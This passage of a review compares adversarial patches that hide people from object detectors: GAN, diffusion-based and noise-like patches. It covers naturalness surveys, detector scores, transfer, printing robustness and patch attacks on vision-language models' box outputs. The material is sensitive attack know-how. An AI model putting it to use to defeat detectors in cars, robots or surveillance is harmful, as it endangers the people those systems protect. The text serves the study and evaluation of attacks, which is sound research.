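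This figure can't be compared with DM-NAP's 69.29% either. Each participant had to choose exactly four patches, even if they found ten natural or none. The set included no real photograph to show how far the best patch was from an ordinary picture. The fixed number of choices also meant that a vote for one patch left fewer for the others. Diff-NAT had six patches in the set, so it could not have averaged more than 67% even if it had received every vote.

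### Scores from a program

User studies take time, and some groups use a neural network instead. Miao and colleagues scored AdvLogo's patches with an aesthetic model built on ViT-L/14, a large image encoder. Such models usually learn from people's ratings of how good pictures look, then predict the ratings of new pictures. AdvLogo's patches consistently scored higher than the GAN patches.

An aesthetic score is related to how natural a patch looks, since distorted animals tend to be ugly. But most holiday snapshots look natural without being very beautiful, and an abstract painting can be beautiful without looking like a photograph. The score also doesn't depend on the prompt, so a good picture of the wrong animal can still score well.

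The CLIP similarity that Wang and colleagues use comes closer to testing whether BadPatch still shows what the user chose. It is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for GPT-4o's description $t$ of the original picture and for the finished patch $P$:

$$\text{sim}(t,P) = \frac{f(t)\cdot g(P)}{\lVert f(t)\rVert\,\lVert g(P)\rVert}$$

where $f$ is CLIP's text encoder and $g$ its image encoder. The loss of a detail, such as a dog's blue collar, is likely to count only if the description mentions it. The scale is also hard to interpret. The raw cosine between a picture and a fitting caption is usually somewhere around 0.3, so the values of 60% to 78% for BadPatch probably come from some rescaling. They are useful for comparing versions of the same patch, for example to see how much similarity a second round of optimisation loses, but a similarity of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the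 picture survived.

Suppose a user asks for a Pomeranian and gets a beautifully lit photograph of an owl. The picture would probably get a high aesthetic score, and nearly everyone would rate it as natural, but its CLIP similarity to "a photo of a Pomeranian" would be low. If the user instead gets a Pomeranian with a third eye, the CLIP similarity may still be high because most of the picture fits the words, but people would reject it as unnatural. Lin and colleagues had a problem similar to the owl example when they added too much noise and got good-looking pictures that no longer showed the intended subject.

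People can also judge whether a patch shows the right thing, separately from how natural it looks. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), a study of painted patterns for cars, asked 106 people to identify each pattern from eight options, including "I cannot tell what it is", and 49.6% recognised what the study's own pattern showed. That pattern scored 60.4% on a separate question about naturalness.

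A traffic-sign patch can also fail by looking too much like a real sign. Ma and colleagues asked people whether they saw a real stop sign and whether the image looked realistic. Sato and colleagues' images with the word "STOP" did well on realism, at 63%, but most people also took them for real signs. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) likewise requires a stealthy patch to look natural without resembling the sign the detector is meant to see. However, its loss only measures the pixel distance between the patch and a picture of a red camellia, which the researchers chose partly because it resembles a stop sign in colour and structure. A patch close to that picture therefore isn't guaranteed to look like only a flower to people.

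### From a natural picture to an unnoticed one

Many papers treat a good naturalness score as evidence that nobody will notice the attack. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 participants looked at attacked images one at a time and labelled each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They chose "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time for the new attack, AdvCam, compared with 77.3% for a conventional small perturbation and 19.0% for a conspicuous patch. The paper presents these percentages as "stealthiness" scores. Chen and colleagues also asked only about naturalness, but they conclude from the ratings that people are less likely to judge their patches malicious.

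Surveys may overstate or understate how noticeable a patch would be in public. Participants know to look for something unnatural and see the patch close up, so they may spot a deformed paw that no passer-by would. But they also see the patch without its surroundings. A passer-by sees a person with a large picture on their chest, and might remark on it even if the picture is flawless.

The definition of "natural" given to participants also matters. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), which also makes patches with GANs, told its 40 participants that a natural image depicts the real world, with realistic scenes and genuine lighting. Under this definition a cartoon is unnatural, even though cartoons are common on T-shirts.

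In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the group behind PG-ECAP) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty of the papers emphasised that their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 included no experiment to check this. The five that asked people to judge this used very different procedures.

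Li and colleagues then ran their own study on attacks that cover cars. The 126 participants viewed pictures from a driving simulator for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and rated naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged only 2.77. The method from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* was rated lower than MeshAdv, although it had beaten MeshAdv by at least 17 points in its own paper, so a method's lead in the paper that introduced it may not hold in other studies.

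Viewing conditions also affected the ratings. Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and choosing favourable conditions raised the ratings by up to 34.73%. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural from 10 metres away and from some angles. A survey that shows every patch once, flat and at full size, could therefore rank two patches in the wrong order for the conditions in which people will wear them.

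The eye tracking comes a little closer to measuring attention. Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed concentrated or rested more on the car. But they were already examining each picture to rate it, so the result can't show whether they would have noticed the car in the street.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) comes closest to a realistic test for clothing. The researchers put different patterns, including the GAN patch, on the same computer model of a T-shirt and had 93 people rate how natural eight pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Their own pattern, a camouflage texture, averaged 4.89, higher than the other five adversarial patterns but lower than two ordinary textures, which averaged 6.08 and 5.05. Camouflage blobs don't depict anything, so they would do badly under the definition in *Patch of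 Invisibility*, but people are used to seeing them on clothes. The study didn't include a diffusion patch or measure whether anyone would notice the shirts.

A study can directly test whether people notice a patch. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of images, one clean and one attacked, and asked which was which. They identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older attack. However, these patches are nearly invisible changes to an image file, and the participants could compare each attacked image with the clean version, which passers-by can't do.

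There seems to be no published test of whether bystanders notice a worn adversarial patch, whether made with a diffusion model or otherwise. Wang and colleagues could have run one when they photographed 20 people wearing BadPatch shirts in places that included a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall, but they used the photographs to test a detector and don't report how passers-by reacted. A useful test could send people through such a place in adversarial shirts and ask passers-by what they remembered. It would also need wearers in ordinary printed shirts for comparison, because a large picture of a Pomeranian on a shirt may draw comments whether or not it hides the wearer from a detector.

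## Attack success compared with GAN patches

Most people who compared the two found DM-NAP more natural than the GAN patch, but the two are much closer in attack strength. The papers on DM-NAP, AdvLogo, BadPatch and Diff-NAT each report results in which the diffusion patch beats the GAN patch. However, their scores for the GAN patch differ so much that simply combining their tables would be misleading.

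### On the detector a patch was made for

The fairest white-box comparison is between the scores of Hu and colleagues for the GAN patch and those of Lin and colleagues for DM-NAP. The two groups share an author. Both resize the INRIA photographs to 416 by 416 pixels and compute the score in the same way. For the one GAN patch that appears in both papers, the scores on six detectors agree to within 0.1 points. Yan and colleagues report nearly the same figures for these two methods, except on YOLOv4-tiny, so Diff-NAT can go in the same table (AP or mAP, lower is stronger):

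| Detector attacked | GAN patch | DM-NAP | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 11.62% | 4.37% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 28.53% | 22.87% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 8.31% | 5.63% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 14.47% | 13.71% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 8.45% | 9.64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 37.81% | 31.99% |
| Average | 21.80% | 18.20% | 14.70% |

Each figure comes from a single patch, and chance affects the results a good deal. Hu and colleagues made three GAN patches for YOLOv4-tiny that differed only in their starting point. The three averaged 14.95%, with a standard deviation of 4.44 percentage points, according to *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). If one of them is the 8.67% patch in the table, as it appears to be, the other two must both have scored about 18%.

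DM-NAP's leads of 0.2 to 1.7 points on three of the detectors are therefore too small to mean much. Its leads of 4.7 to 8.2 points on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN are more convincing. If the two methods were equally strong, DM-NAP would lead on all six detectors, as it does here, only once in 64 times by chance. But Hu and colleagues write that they optimised their patches further for better performance, and Lin and colleagues call their results the best available. The table therefore compares each group's good runs, and a group that made more attempts would have an advantage.

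Diff-NAT has the lowest AP on every detector in Yan and colleagues' own table. On YOLOv4-tiny, it ranks first against their scores for the GAN patch (23.70%) and DM-NAP (23.15%), but third against the original scores for those patches. Its lead over DM-NAP on YOLOv4 is also less than a point, but on the other four detectors it leads by 2.7 to 7.3 points.

BadPatch and the GAN patch have about the same attack success rate on YOLOv4-tiny. Wang and colleagues report 79.1% for BadPatch and 78.9% for the GAN patch. BadPatch lowers AP further, to 9.2% compared with 13.7%. After its first round of optimisation, BadPatch had a slightly lower success rate than the GAN patch, at 75.5%, and it caught up only after the second.

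These patches also have to work on photographs outside the training set. Yan and colleagues tested patches made for YOLOv4 on pictures from the COCO dataset and from surveillance cameras. On COCO, the GAN patch scored 33.56% and Diff-NAT scored 25.79%. On the surveillance pictures, they scored 5.87% and 3.45%. The GAN patch's score differed by almost 28 points between the two sets of pictures, far more than the difference of less than 8 points between the two methods on either set.

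Lin and colleagues' results on YOLOv4-tiny are similarly mixed. When the patches were trained on INRIA and tested on MPII, a dataset of people in varied poses, the GAN patch scored 0.51% and DM-NAP 2.38%, where lower is better. DM-NAP did better when the patches were trained on MPII and tested on INRIA, scoring 15.59% against the GAN patch's 22.05%.

### On other detectors

Lin and colleagues also tested patches on nine detectors and averaged the results:

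| Patch | Made for | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-like patch of Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 19.86% |
| DM-NAP | All nine detectors | 32.35% |
| GAN patch | YOLOv4-tiny | 36.99% |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 38.35% |
| Unoptimised generated picture | None | 66.21% |
| Random noise | None | 72.78% |

The DM-NAP paper concludes that its patch attacks more strongly than the GAN patch, but only the version trained on all nine detectors has a lower average (lower means a stronger attack), and every test of that version is white-box. When both patches are made for YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch is slightly stronger, averaging 40.5% on the other eight detectors compared with 42.1% for DM-NAP. Each patch is stronger on four of the eight, and the GAN patch's average is helped by two large leads, of 22 points on YOLOv4 and 15 on YOLOv5.

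A fuller comparison covers all 30 pairings in which a patch is trained on one of the six detectors that both papers attacked and tested on another. DM-NAP patches average 45.2% and GAN patches 43.6%, so DM-NAP's white-box advantage disappears. Which method transfers better depends heavily on the training detector. Patches trained on YOLOv3 average 39.8% with DM-NAP and 50.7% with the GAN, while those trained on Faster R-CNN average 44.9% with DM-NAP and 37.0% with the GAN.

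Diff-NAT transfers better than the GAN patch on average. Yan and colleagues tested both across 20 pairs of training and test detectors, using four training detectors. Diff-NAT averages 38.4% and the GAN patch 43.6%, where a lower score means a stronger attack, and Diff-NAT is ahead in 15 of the pairs. The clearest exception is for patches trained on YOLOv3-tiny and tested on YOLOv3, where the GAN patch scores 28.81% and Diff-NAT 50.95%. This is odd because YOLOv3 is a larger relative of YOLOv3-tiny. Diff-NAT has the best averages of the diffusion methods, but it can still be much weaker than the GAN patch for a particular pair of detectors.

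AdvLogo appears to have the largest advantage of all. Miao and colleagues made patches for each of seven detectors and averaged the mAP on the other six:

| Made for | GAN patch | AdvLogo | Noise-like patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 62.04% | 44.13% | 39.52% |
| YOLOv3 | 58.19% | 46.92% | 58.19% |
| YOLOv4 | 65.01% | 49.52% | 39.27% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 50.32% | 44.52% | 59.03% |
| YOLOv5 | 59.28% | 40.76% | 51.43% |
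| Faster R-CNN | 55.44% | 54.93% | 28.78% |
| SSD | 69.35% | 54.43% | 51.54% |

AdvLogo beats the GAN patch in all seven rows, by 18 points when the patch is made for YOLOv2 but by only half a point for Faster R-CNN. However, several of these GAN patches do little or no better than the plain grey square that Hu and colleagues tested.

### Four scores for one baseline

YOLOv4-tiny shows how far the papers disagree. These are their white-box scores for patches made for that detector:

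| Results from | GAN patch | DM-NAP | AdvLogo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8.67% | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 8.67% | 8.45% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 13.7% | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 23.70% | 23.15% | 78.17% |
| Miao and colleagues | 57.58% | – | 22.51% |

The 13.7% result needs no special explanation, because it is close to the average for the three GAN patches made from different starting points. If anything, it is more typical than the 8.67% result.

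The figures of 23.70% and 23.15% probably come from a copy of YOLOv4-tiny with different weights. In Yan and colleagues' table, the GAN patch's scores on the other five detectors match the published ones to the second decimal place, and DM-NAP's differ by about a point at most. On YOLOv4-tiny, though, the patches each method made for that detector score about 15 points worse than published. Testing the old patches on new weights would have this effect, since a patch fitted closely to one set of weights loses the most effectiveness when they change. A different confidence threshold alone seems a less likely cause, because the GAN patch made for Faster R-CNN scores almost the same on YOLOv4-tiny in both papers (29.06% and 28.68%).

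If this is right, Diff-NAT had an unfair advantage on YOLOv4-tiny, because Yan and colleagues optimised it against their own copy of the model, while the GAN patch and DM-NAP were transferred from another copy. Its 14-point lead would come from comparing a white-box attack with two transfer attacks. The transfer results are a safer comparison, and without the YOLOv4-tiny tests, Diff-NAT still leads the GAN patch by about five points on average.

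Some papers copy the GAN patch's published scores instead of rerunning it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* repeats five of the six white-box scores from 2021, all except the 8.67%. This avoids a bad rerun of the baseline, but the new method may then be tested on a different copy of the detector or with a different patch size.

Patch size alone can change a score enormously. Hu and colleagues tested GAN patches of several sizes on YOLOv4-tiny:

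| Patch scale | AP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.64% |
| 0.25 | 5.92% |
| 0.2 | 17.27% |
| 0.15 | 36.82% |
| 0.1 | 74.60% |

They normally use a scale of 0.2, which they describe as 20% of the person's box. Miao and colleagues train AdvLogo at 0.15 and test at 0.2. If both groups measure scale in the same way, size can't explain why the GAN patch rose to 57.58%. But interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that a scale of about 0.12 would produce that score, so a modest difference in how the groups define scale could change the score a lot.

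The tests by Miao and colleagues seem somewhat easier for the detectors. Their unoptimised picture of a dog left YOLOv4-tiny at 78.13%, compared with 63.84% for Lin and colleagues' unoptimised picture. The difference averages about 6 points over the five detector models that both papers clearly share. A smaller patch would have this effect, and so would a different input size for the photographs, which Miao and colleagues don't list among their settings. The minimum confidence may differ too. Programs that compute AP usually first discard boxes below this minimum, and if it is high, weakly detected people count as missed, which makes every patch look stronger.

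None of this explains why, for four of the seven detectors in their table, a GAN patch made for a different detector worked better than the detector's own. A patch normally works best on the detector it was made for, but on YOLOv4 and SSD, the detector's own GAN patch was the worst of all seven. The optimisation evidently failed for several of these patches. A change of subject or generator might account for some of the weakness. Hu and colleagues' own GAN patches for YOLOv4-tiny scored 25% with a peacock and between 34% and 40% with anime faces from a different GAN (lower is stronger). But even the weakest of those patches is far stronger than one that scores 57.58%.

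AdvLogo also performed worse when another group tested it. Its score on YOLOv4-tiny went from 22.51% in Miao and colleagues' table to 78.17% in Yan and colleagues', and on YOLOv4 from 33.08% to 60.92%. The 78.17% is almost the same as the score of Miao and colleagues' unoptimised dog. This can happen without bad faith, because the people who invent a method know which learning rate, starting picture and stopping point it needs, while a rival group may run it only once with the default settings.

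AdvLogo's large lead over the GAN patch therefore disappears when AdvLogo is compared with the scores that Hu and colleagues published. In white-box tests, AdvLogo is weaker on four of the five detectors the papers share. On transfer from YOLOv2 to the other four, the two patches are nearly equal, averaging 41.1% for AdvLogo and 42.9% for the GAN patch. This comparison is also rough, and the gentler tests put AdvLogo at a disadvantage, so AdvLogo may well transfer somewhat better than the GAN patch, but probably not by 18 points.

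The evidence that DM-NAP performs about as well as the GAN patch is much stronger, because those results come from closely related groups using nearly the same test. The evidence is also much stronger for Diff-NAT's white-box lead on the detectors other than YOLOv4-tiny, though the exact size of that lead is uncertain because the results use only one patch per detector.

### Does looking natural have to weaken an attack?

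In one sense, the trade-off that Hu and colleagues call inevitable must exist. Natural pictures, $\mathcal{N}$, are a subset of all the pictures a printer can produce, $\mathcal{A}$, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{N}} L_{\text{det}}(P)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{A}} L_{\text{det}}(P)$$

But the inequality allows the best natural patch to be as strong as the best unrestricted one. No method is guaranteed to find either patch, and the inequality applies only to the detector and photographs used to compute the loss. A natural patch could still be stronger on a different detector.

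In white-box tests, diffusion patches have been less effective than noise-like ones. Miao and colleagues' noise-like patch beats AdvLogo on all seven detectors, with an average of 13.0% against 34.5% (lower is better). In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the noise-like patch that Thys and colleagues optimised against YOLOv2 alone beats the DM-NAP patches on YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv4-tiny and YOLOv7-tiny, even though the DM-NAP patches were made specifically for those detectors.

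How much strength a patch loses by looking natural also depends on the method, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. People preferred DM-NAP to the GAN patch, and it is at least as strong in white-box tests. Diff-NAT is even stronger, and its patches got more votes for naturalness on average than its rivals. Its 4.37% on YOLOv2 is close to the 2.68% that Lin and colleagues measured for the noise-like patch. So a good part of the strength that earlier naturalistic patches lost came from searching badly or too narrowly. But the gap on Faster R-CNN is still large. Diff-NAT reached 31.99% there, while Miao and colleagues got a noise-like patch down to 8.62%, even though their tests seem to be gentler.

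The trade-off between strength and naturalness is easier to see within a single method, as with the GAN patch and BadPatch's second round. But those results come from pushing one search further, and a better search could still find a patch that is both stronger and more natural.

Noise-like patches can transfer poorly because they can fit the quirks of one detector too closely. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues, where lower scores mean stronger attacks, the noise-like patch made for YOLOv4-tiny scored 14.50% on that detector and 59.03% on the others. AdvLogo was weaker on YOLOv4-tiny, at 22.51%, but stronger on the others, at 44.52%. It also transferred better when the patches were made for YOLOv3 or YOLOv5. Requiring the patch to look like a dog may have acted as a kind of regularisation, ruling out fine patterns that only one detector responds to.

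Averaged over all seven training detectors in that table, the two kinds of patch transfer about equally well, at 46.8% for the noise-like patch and 47.9% for AdvLogo. But the noise-like patch made for Faster R-CNN transfers best by far. Lin and colleagues' results also favour the noise-like patch. Of two patches made for YOLOv2, the noise-like one averaged 22.0% on the eight other detectors and DM-NAP 44.9%. Whether natural-looking patches transfer worse therefore depends on which noise-like patch they are compared with, but they transfer much worse than the best one.

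A defence can reverse the ranking. Lin and colleagues found that Segment and Complete, which finds patches in an image and removes them, raised YOLOv2's mAP from 2.68% to 24.53% under the noise-like patch and from 12.06% to 16.32% under the GAN patch, but left it at 11.62% under DM-NAP. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, concludes that naturalistic patches are hard to stop because of how their data are distributed, not because of high-frequency patterns, the cause researchers had commonly assumed.

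### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Most of these results concern old detectors. Diff-NAT appeared in 2026 but was tested on six detectors from 2015 to 2020. The newest detector Lin and colleagues used was YOLOv7-tiny, from 2022. DM-NAP patches made for each detector lowered the score of YOLOv7-tiny to 25.32% and that of Deformable DETR, a transformer, to 22.04%. There is no GAN patch made for either detector to compare with.

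Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked eleven newer models. Three are ordinary detectors, and three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object the user names. The other five are compact vision-language models, which take an image and a text request and return the coordinates of a box. Liang and colleagues had full access to each model, optimised a separate noise-like patch against it, and pasted the patch digitally onto photographs.

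Their measure removes the effect of covering the person. They first paste in a grey square of the same size and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail. On photographs like those used for training, it ranged from 18.2% (YOLO-World) to 78.3% (YOLO11s) for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models.

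The same idea can also be applied to BadPatch. On YOLOv4-tiny, the unaltered picture hid 36.9% of people, leaving 63.1% still detected. If the finished patch also hides everyone the unaltered picture hid, its conditional success rate is $(79.1-36.9)/63.1$, or about 67%, compared with the reported 79.1%.

How a vision-language model fails depends mostly on the format of its answer:

| Model | Conditional success rate | Share of images with no box |
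|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% |

InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin a box with a special token, so a patch can prevent the box from appearing just by making that token unlikely. The other three models output coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, so the attack succeeds only if it moves the box far enough away from the person. Liang and colleagues point out that a misplaced box can be more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot or car relying on it gets no sign of the error.

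The low rates for these three models are partly due to how success is defined. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. When Liang and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9, the success rate against Qwen3-VL rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model still produced a box every time. The rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the same patch, the rate for MiniCPM-V was 9.2% with the prompt used in training and 42.7% with another one. For LFM2.5-VL, it fell from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3% with other prompts.

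Attack success against detectors is just as sensitive to the confidence threshold. For the smaller version of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, the success rate was 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1 and 81.2% at 0.4. The patch evidently lowered the detector's confidence for most people without removing them from its output. Two papers that tested the same patch at these two thresholds would therefore disagree about whether it works.

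The study includes no GAN or diffusion patches made for the newer models. It includes photographs of people wearing shirts printed with BadPatch patches, which were made to fool older detectors. Liang and colleagues say the shirts have no effect on any of the models they tested. On the 41 such photographs set aside for testing, all six detectors found every person, and the vision-language models found between 95.1% and 100%. The newer detectors can still be fooled by other patches. When Liang and colleagues pasted a noise-like patch made for YOLO11s onto the same photographs, the detector missed every person it had found behind the grey square.

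## What happens when the patches are printed

The scores compared so far were measured on photographs with the patch pasted in by software. To hide from a real camera, a person has to print the patch, and the detector then receives a picture of the print instead of the original file.

### From the file to the camera

Ink can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so a printer replaces some colours with duller ones. Fabric folds as the wearer moves, hiding parts of the picture. The lighting tints the print, the camera adjusts exposure and colour, and video compression removes some fine detail. A patch also looks narrower when its wearer turns away. Xing and colleagues name colour shift and viewing angle as well-known reasons why patches become less effective after printing.

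A printed patch covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. Suppose a webcam records 1280 by 720 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. At two metres, its frame spans about 2.3 metres, so a patch 40 cm high and 30 cm wide covers about 222 by 166 pixels. Shrinking the frame to the detector's usual width of 416 pixels reduces the patch to 72 by 54 pixels, and at ten metres it would be only about 14 by 11. Most of the detail in a 512-pixel patch therefore never reaches the detector. The usual training loop prepares a patch for this by pasting it onto people of very different sizes and scaling it to fit.

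Hu and colleagues simulated several other disturbances on a finished GAN patch that they had trained without any of them. These are the mAP scores of YOLOv4-tiny, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Disturbance in the test | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 8.67% |
| Creases | 12.77% |
| Blur | 12.92% |
| Tilting within the picture plane | 13.42% |
| Turning away from the camera | 26.25% |
| Shifting the patch on the body | 30.15% |
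| Covering part of the patch | 34.92% |
| All of these | 63.37% |

Creases and blur did fairly little harm to the patch's effectiveness, at least in simulation, while turning, shifting and covering the patch did much more harm. Training a patch with a disturbance rarely made it more robust to that disturbance. It helped with tilting, where mAP fell from 13.42% to 10.16%, but with creases mAP rose from 12.77% to 15.03%. The small increases may be due to chance, because retraining produces a new patch and mAP varies by several percentage points between GAN patches from different starting points.

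### What each method prepares for

Hu and colleagues printed a patch from their standard training, in which it always faced the camera and they applied no additional transformations. Lin and colleagues trained DM-NAP with added noise and random changes to brightness and contrast, but they didn't simulate folds or turning, and their loss has no term for printable colours. For Diff-NAT, Yan and colleagues describe only pasting the patch and lowering the detection loss. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* goes much further. The researchers modelled whole garments in 3D to narrow the gap between digital and real clothes, then printed the pieces on fabric and had them made into T-shirts and trousers.

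Chen and colleagues include printability in the loss of the Latent Diffusion Patch. They start from a list $C$ of colours that printers can produce and penalise each pixel of the patch by its distance to the nearest one:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{i,j}\,\min_{c\in C}\,\lVert P_{i,j}-c\rVert_2$$

A pure green pixel has red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.2, 0.7, 0.3), the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.04+0.09+0.09}\approx 0.47$, and it shrinks as the optimisation moves the pixel towards that duller green. The penalty is zero if every pixel matches a printable colour.

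The term has a weight of only 0.01. If the program averages it over the pixels, a typical distance of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the loss, which the detection loss would easily outweigh. If the program sums it over the pixels, as in the formula, the term could dominate. Chen and colleagues don't compare prints made with and without the term, so its benefit is unknown. The term also can't correct for a printer that turns one printable colour into another, or for yellow light in a corridor.

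### The printed tests

The tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Patch | Print | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN patch | 40 × 30 cm, T-shirt | YOLOv4-tiny | Recall of 24% to 44% |
| DM-NAP | 40 × 30 cm, T-shirt | YOLOv4-tiny | mAP of 21% to 29% |
| Latent Diffusion Patch | 23 and 33 cm squares, cardboard | YOLOv3 | 75% attack success indoors |
| PG-ECAP | Repeated all over a long-sleeved shirt | YOLOv5 | Wearer missed in 94% of frames |
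| Diff-NAT | 40 cm square, attached to the body | Four detectors | Example photographs |

Lin and colleagues filmed two people about two metres from a 720p webcam, indoors and outdoors, as they moved back and forth and from side to side. For the people wearing the DM-NAP shirt, the reported mAP was 23.33% and 28.80% in the two indoor scenes, and 22.72% and 24.50% in the two outdoor scenes. A lower mAP is better for the attack.

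Hu and colleagues had tested the GAN patch in much the same way, with one person in the adversarial shirt beside another in an ordinary one. According to *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, they used the same model of webcam and the same kind of heat-transfer print. The detector's recall on the wearer was 23.80% in a lab, 24.49% in a living room, 38.46% in a hallway, 44.33% on a balcony and 43.14% on grass. Without the adversarial shirt, recall was 100% in all five places. Their text also singles out the best indoor and outdoor results.

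The GAN patch's 43.14% outdoors is recall, while DM-NAP's 22.72% is mAP, so the two figures don't show that the diffusion model nearly halved detection. When Lin and colleagues tested the GAN shirt themselves and scored it by mAP, the difference was much smaller.

Chen and colleagues filmed people holding a printed Latent Diffusion Patch on cardboard, two to three metres from an iPhone 13. They filmed indoors, outdoors and in a dim corridor, then ran the detector on random frames. Cardboard stays flat, so the 75% success rate indoors doesn't show how well the patch would work on a shirt. Of the two print sizes, the 33 cm square has about twice the area of the 23 cm one.

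Li and colleagues' leafy PG-ECAP shirt has the highest success rate in the table, at 94%, but its pattern covers the whole garment, so this result is weak evidence of how well a single leafy square would work.

Yan and colleagues photographed volunteers with Diff-NAT, DM-NAP and GAN patches in various places. In the photographs they show, the detector misses people with Diff-NAT patches and finds people with the others, and they conclude that their method has a significant advantage in the physical world. They give no success rate, however, and a few photographs can't support that conclusion, because even a good patch will fail in some photographs if enough are taken. The GAN shirt did best in the lab, and even there YOLOv4-tiny found its wearer in about one frame in four.

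AdvT-shirt-1K, the dataset that Wang and colleagues made with BadPatch, covers the widest range of real conditions. It has 1,131 annotated photographs of 20 people wearing nine printed designs, alone and in groups, indoors and outdoors. The photographs of each design, about 126 on average, are probably more informative than thousands of consecutive frames from one video, in which the person, the light and the background hardly change. Other groups can run new detectors on the photographs without printing anything, as Liang and colleagues did. But the shirts all carry BadPatch designs, so the dataset can't be used to compare them with GAN patches in the same places.

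Miao and colleagues report no printed test of AdvLogo.

### Do diffusion patches survive printing better than GAN patches?

The only direct measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, who filmed DM-NAP and GAN shirts under the same conditions in two scenes:

| | DM-NAP | GAN patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted in software | 8.45% | 8.67% |
| Filmed, one scene | 21.21% | 25.00% |
| Filmed, other scene | 27.45% | 33.21% |

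Both patches got weaker, and the GAN patch lost more. The two were nearly equal in software, but when filmed, DM-NAP led by 3.8 points in one scene and 5.8 in the other. This is some evidence that DM-NAP survives printing better, but it is weak. Lin and colleagues tested only one patch per method and don't say whether the two people swapped shirts. If each person wore only one of the shirts, differences in build or movement could account for a few points.

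DM-NAP's lead may also not be due to the diffusion model. Its training included changes in brightness, contrast and noise, while Hu and colleagues list no such changes for the patch they printed. Adding fresh noise before every redrawing varies the DM-NAP patch further. A GAN patch trained with the same variation might do equally well, although the GAN's poor results with simulated disturbances make that uncertain.

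Printing also doesn't account for the whole drop in performance from software to film. Hu and colleagues found that people in INRIA who took up more of the image were harder to hide. At their usual patch scale, AP was 17% for people who covered less than a fifth of the image and 28% for those who covered more. Somebody two metres from the webcam in the earlier example would cover about a fifth of the frame, more than most people in INRIA do. So the filmed scores might have been worse than the INRIA ones even with a perfect print.

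Smooth, ordinary pictures also print more faithfully, which is an indirect argument for diffusion patches. Colours in a photograph mostly change gradually, and manufacturers design printers and cameras to reproduce photographs well. A noise-like patch with sharp edges and garish colours probably loses more in printing. This is a decent reason to expect naturalistic patches to print better than noise-like ones, but it hardly favours diffusion models over GANs, because a GAN's picture of a dog is fairly smooth too. At 128 pixels, the GAN's picture also has less fine detail to lose than a 512-pixel diffusion patch.

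The argument also confuses how well the picture prints with how well the attack survives printing. A printed dog can look perfect even though the small changes that fooled the detector have disappeared. A noise-like patch can also work after printing, since Thys and colleagues used one on cardboard to hide people from a detector. Simulated blur raised the detector's mAP against the GAN patch by only about four points, so a smoother picture could gain little by resisting blur better.

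None of these tests includes a shirt with an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a dog, although such pictures also make people somewhat harder to detect in software tests. A fairer comparison would have the same people wear shirts with the ordinary, GAN and diffusion dogs in turn, in more than two places.

### How much depends on the scene

The GAN shirt's recall varied by 20 points across five places, several times the gap between the GAN and DM-NAP shirts. Yuan and Zhang (*AdvScene*, 2026) study this variation systematically for patches on rigid objects. They reconstruct a real place in 3D from photographs, attach a finished patch to an object in the reconstruction, and render the scene from many viewpoints to find where the attack still works.

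To check the renderings, they also printed patches and stuck them on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. The aim was to make an image classifier give each object a label of the attacker's choice. The printed patches succeeded in 45% of the photographs overall, but the rate depended heavily on where the camera was:

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
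| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | – |

A single success rate would hide nearly all of this. The 67% is strange because a steep angle should weaken a patch, as it did at close range. The seven objects may not contribute equally to every cell, so a few easy ones could have raised it.

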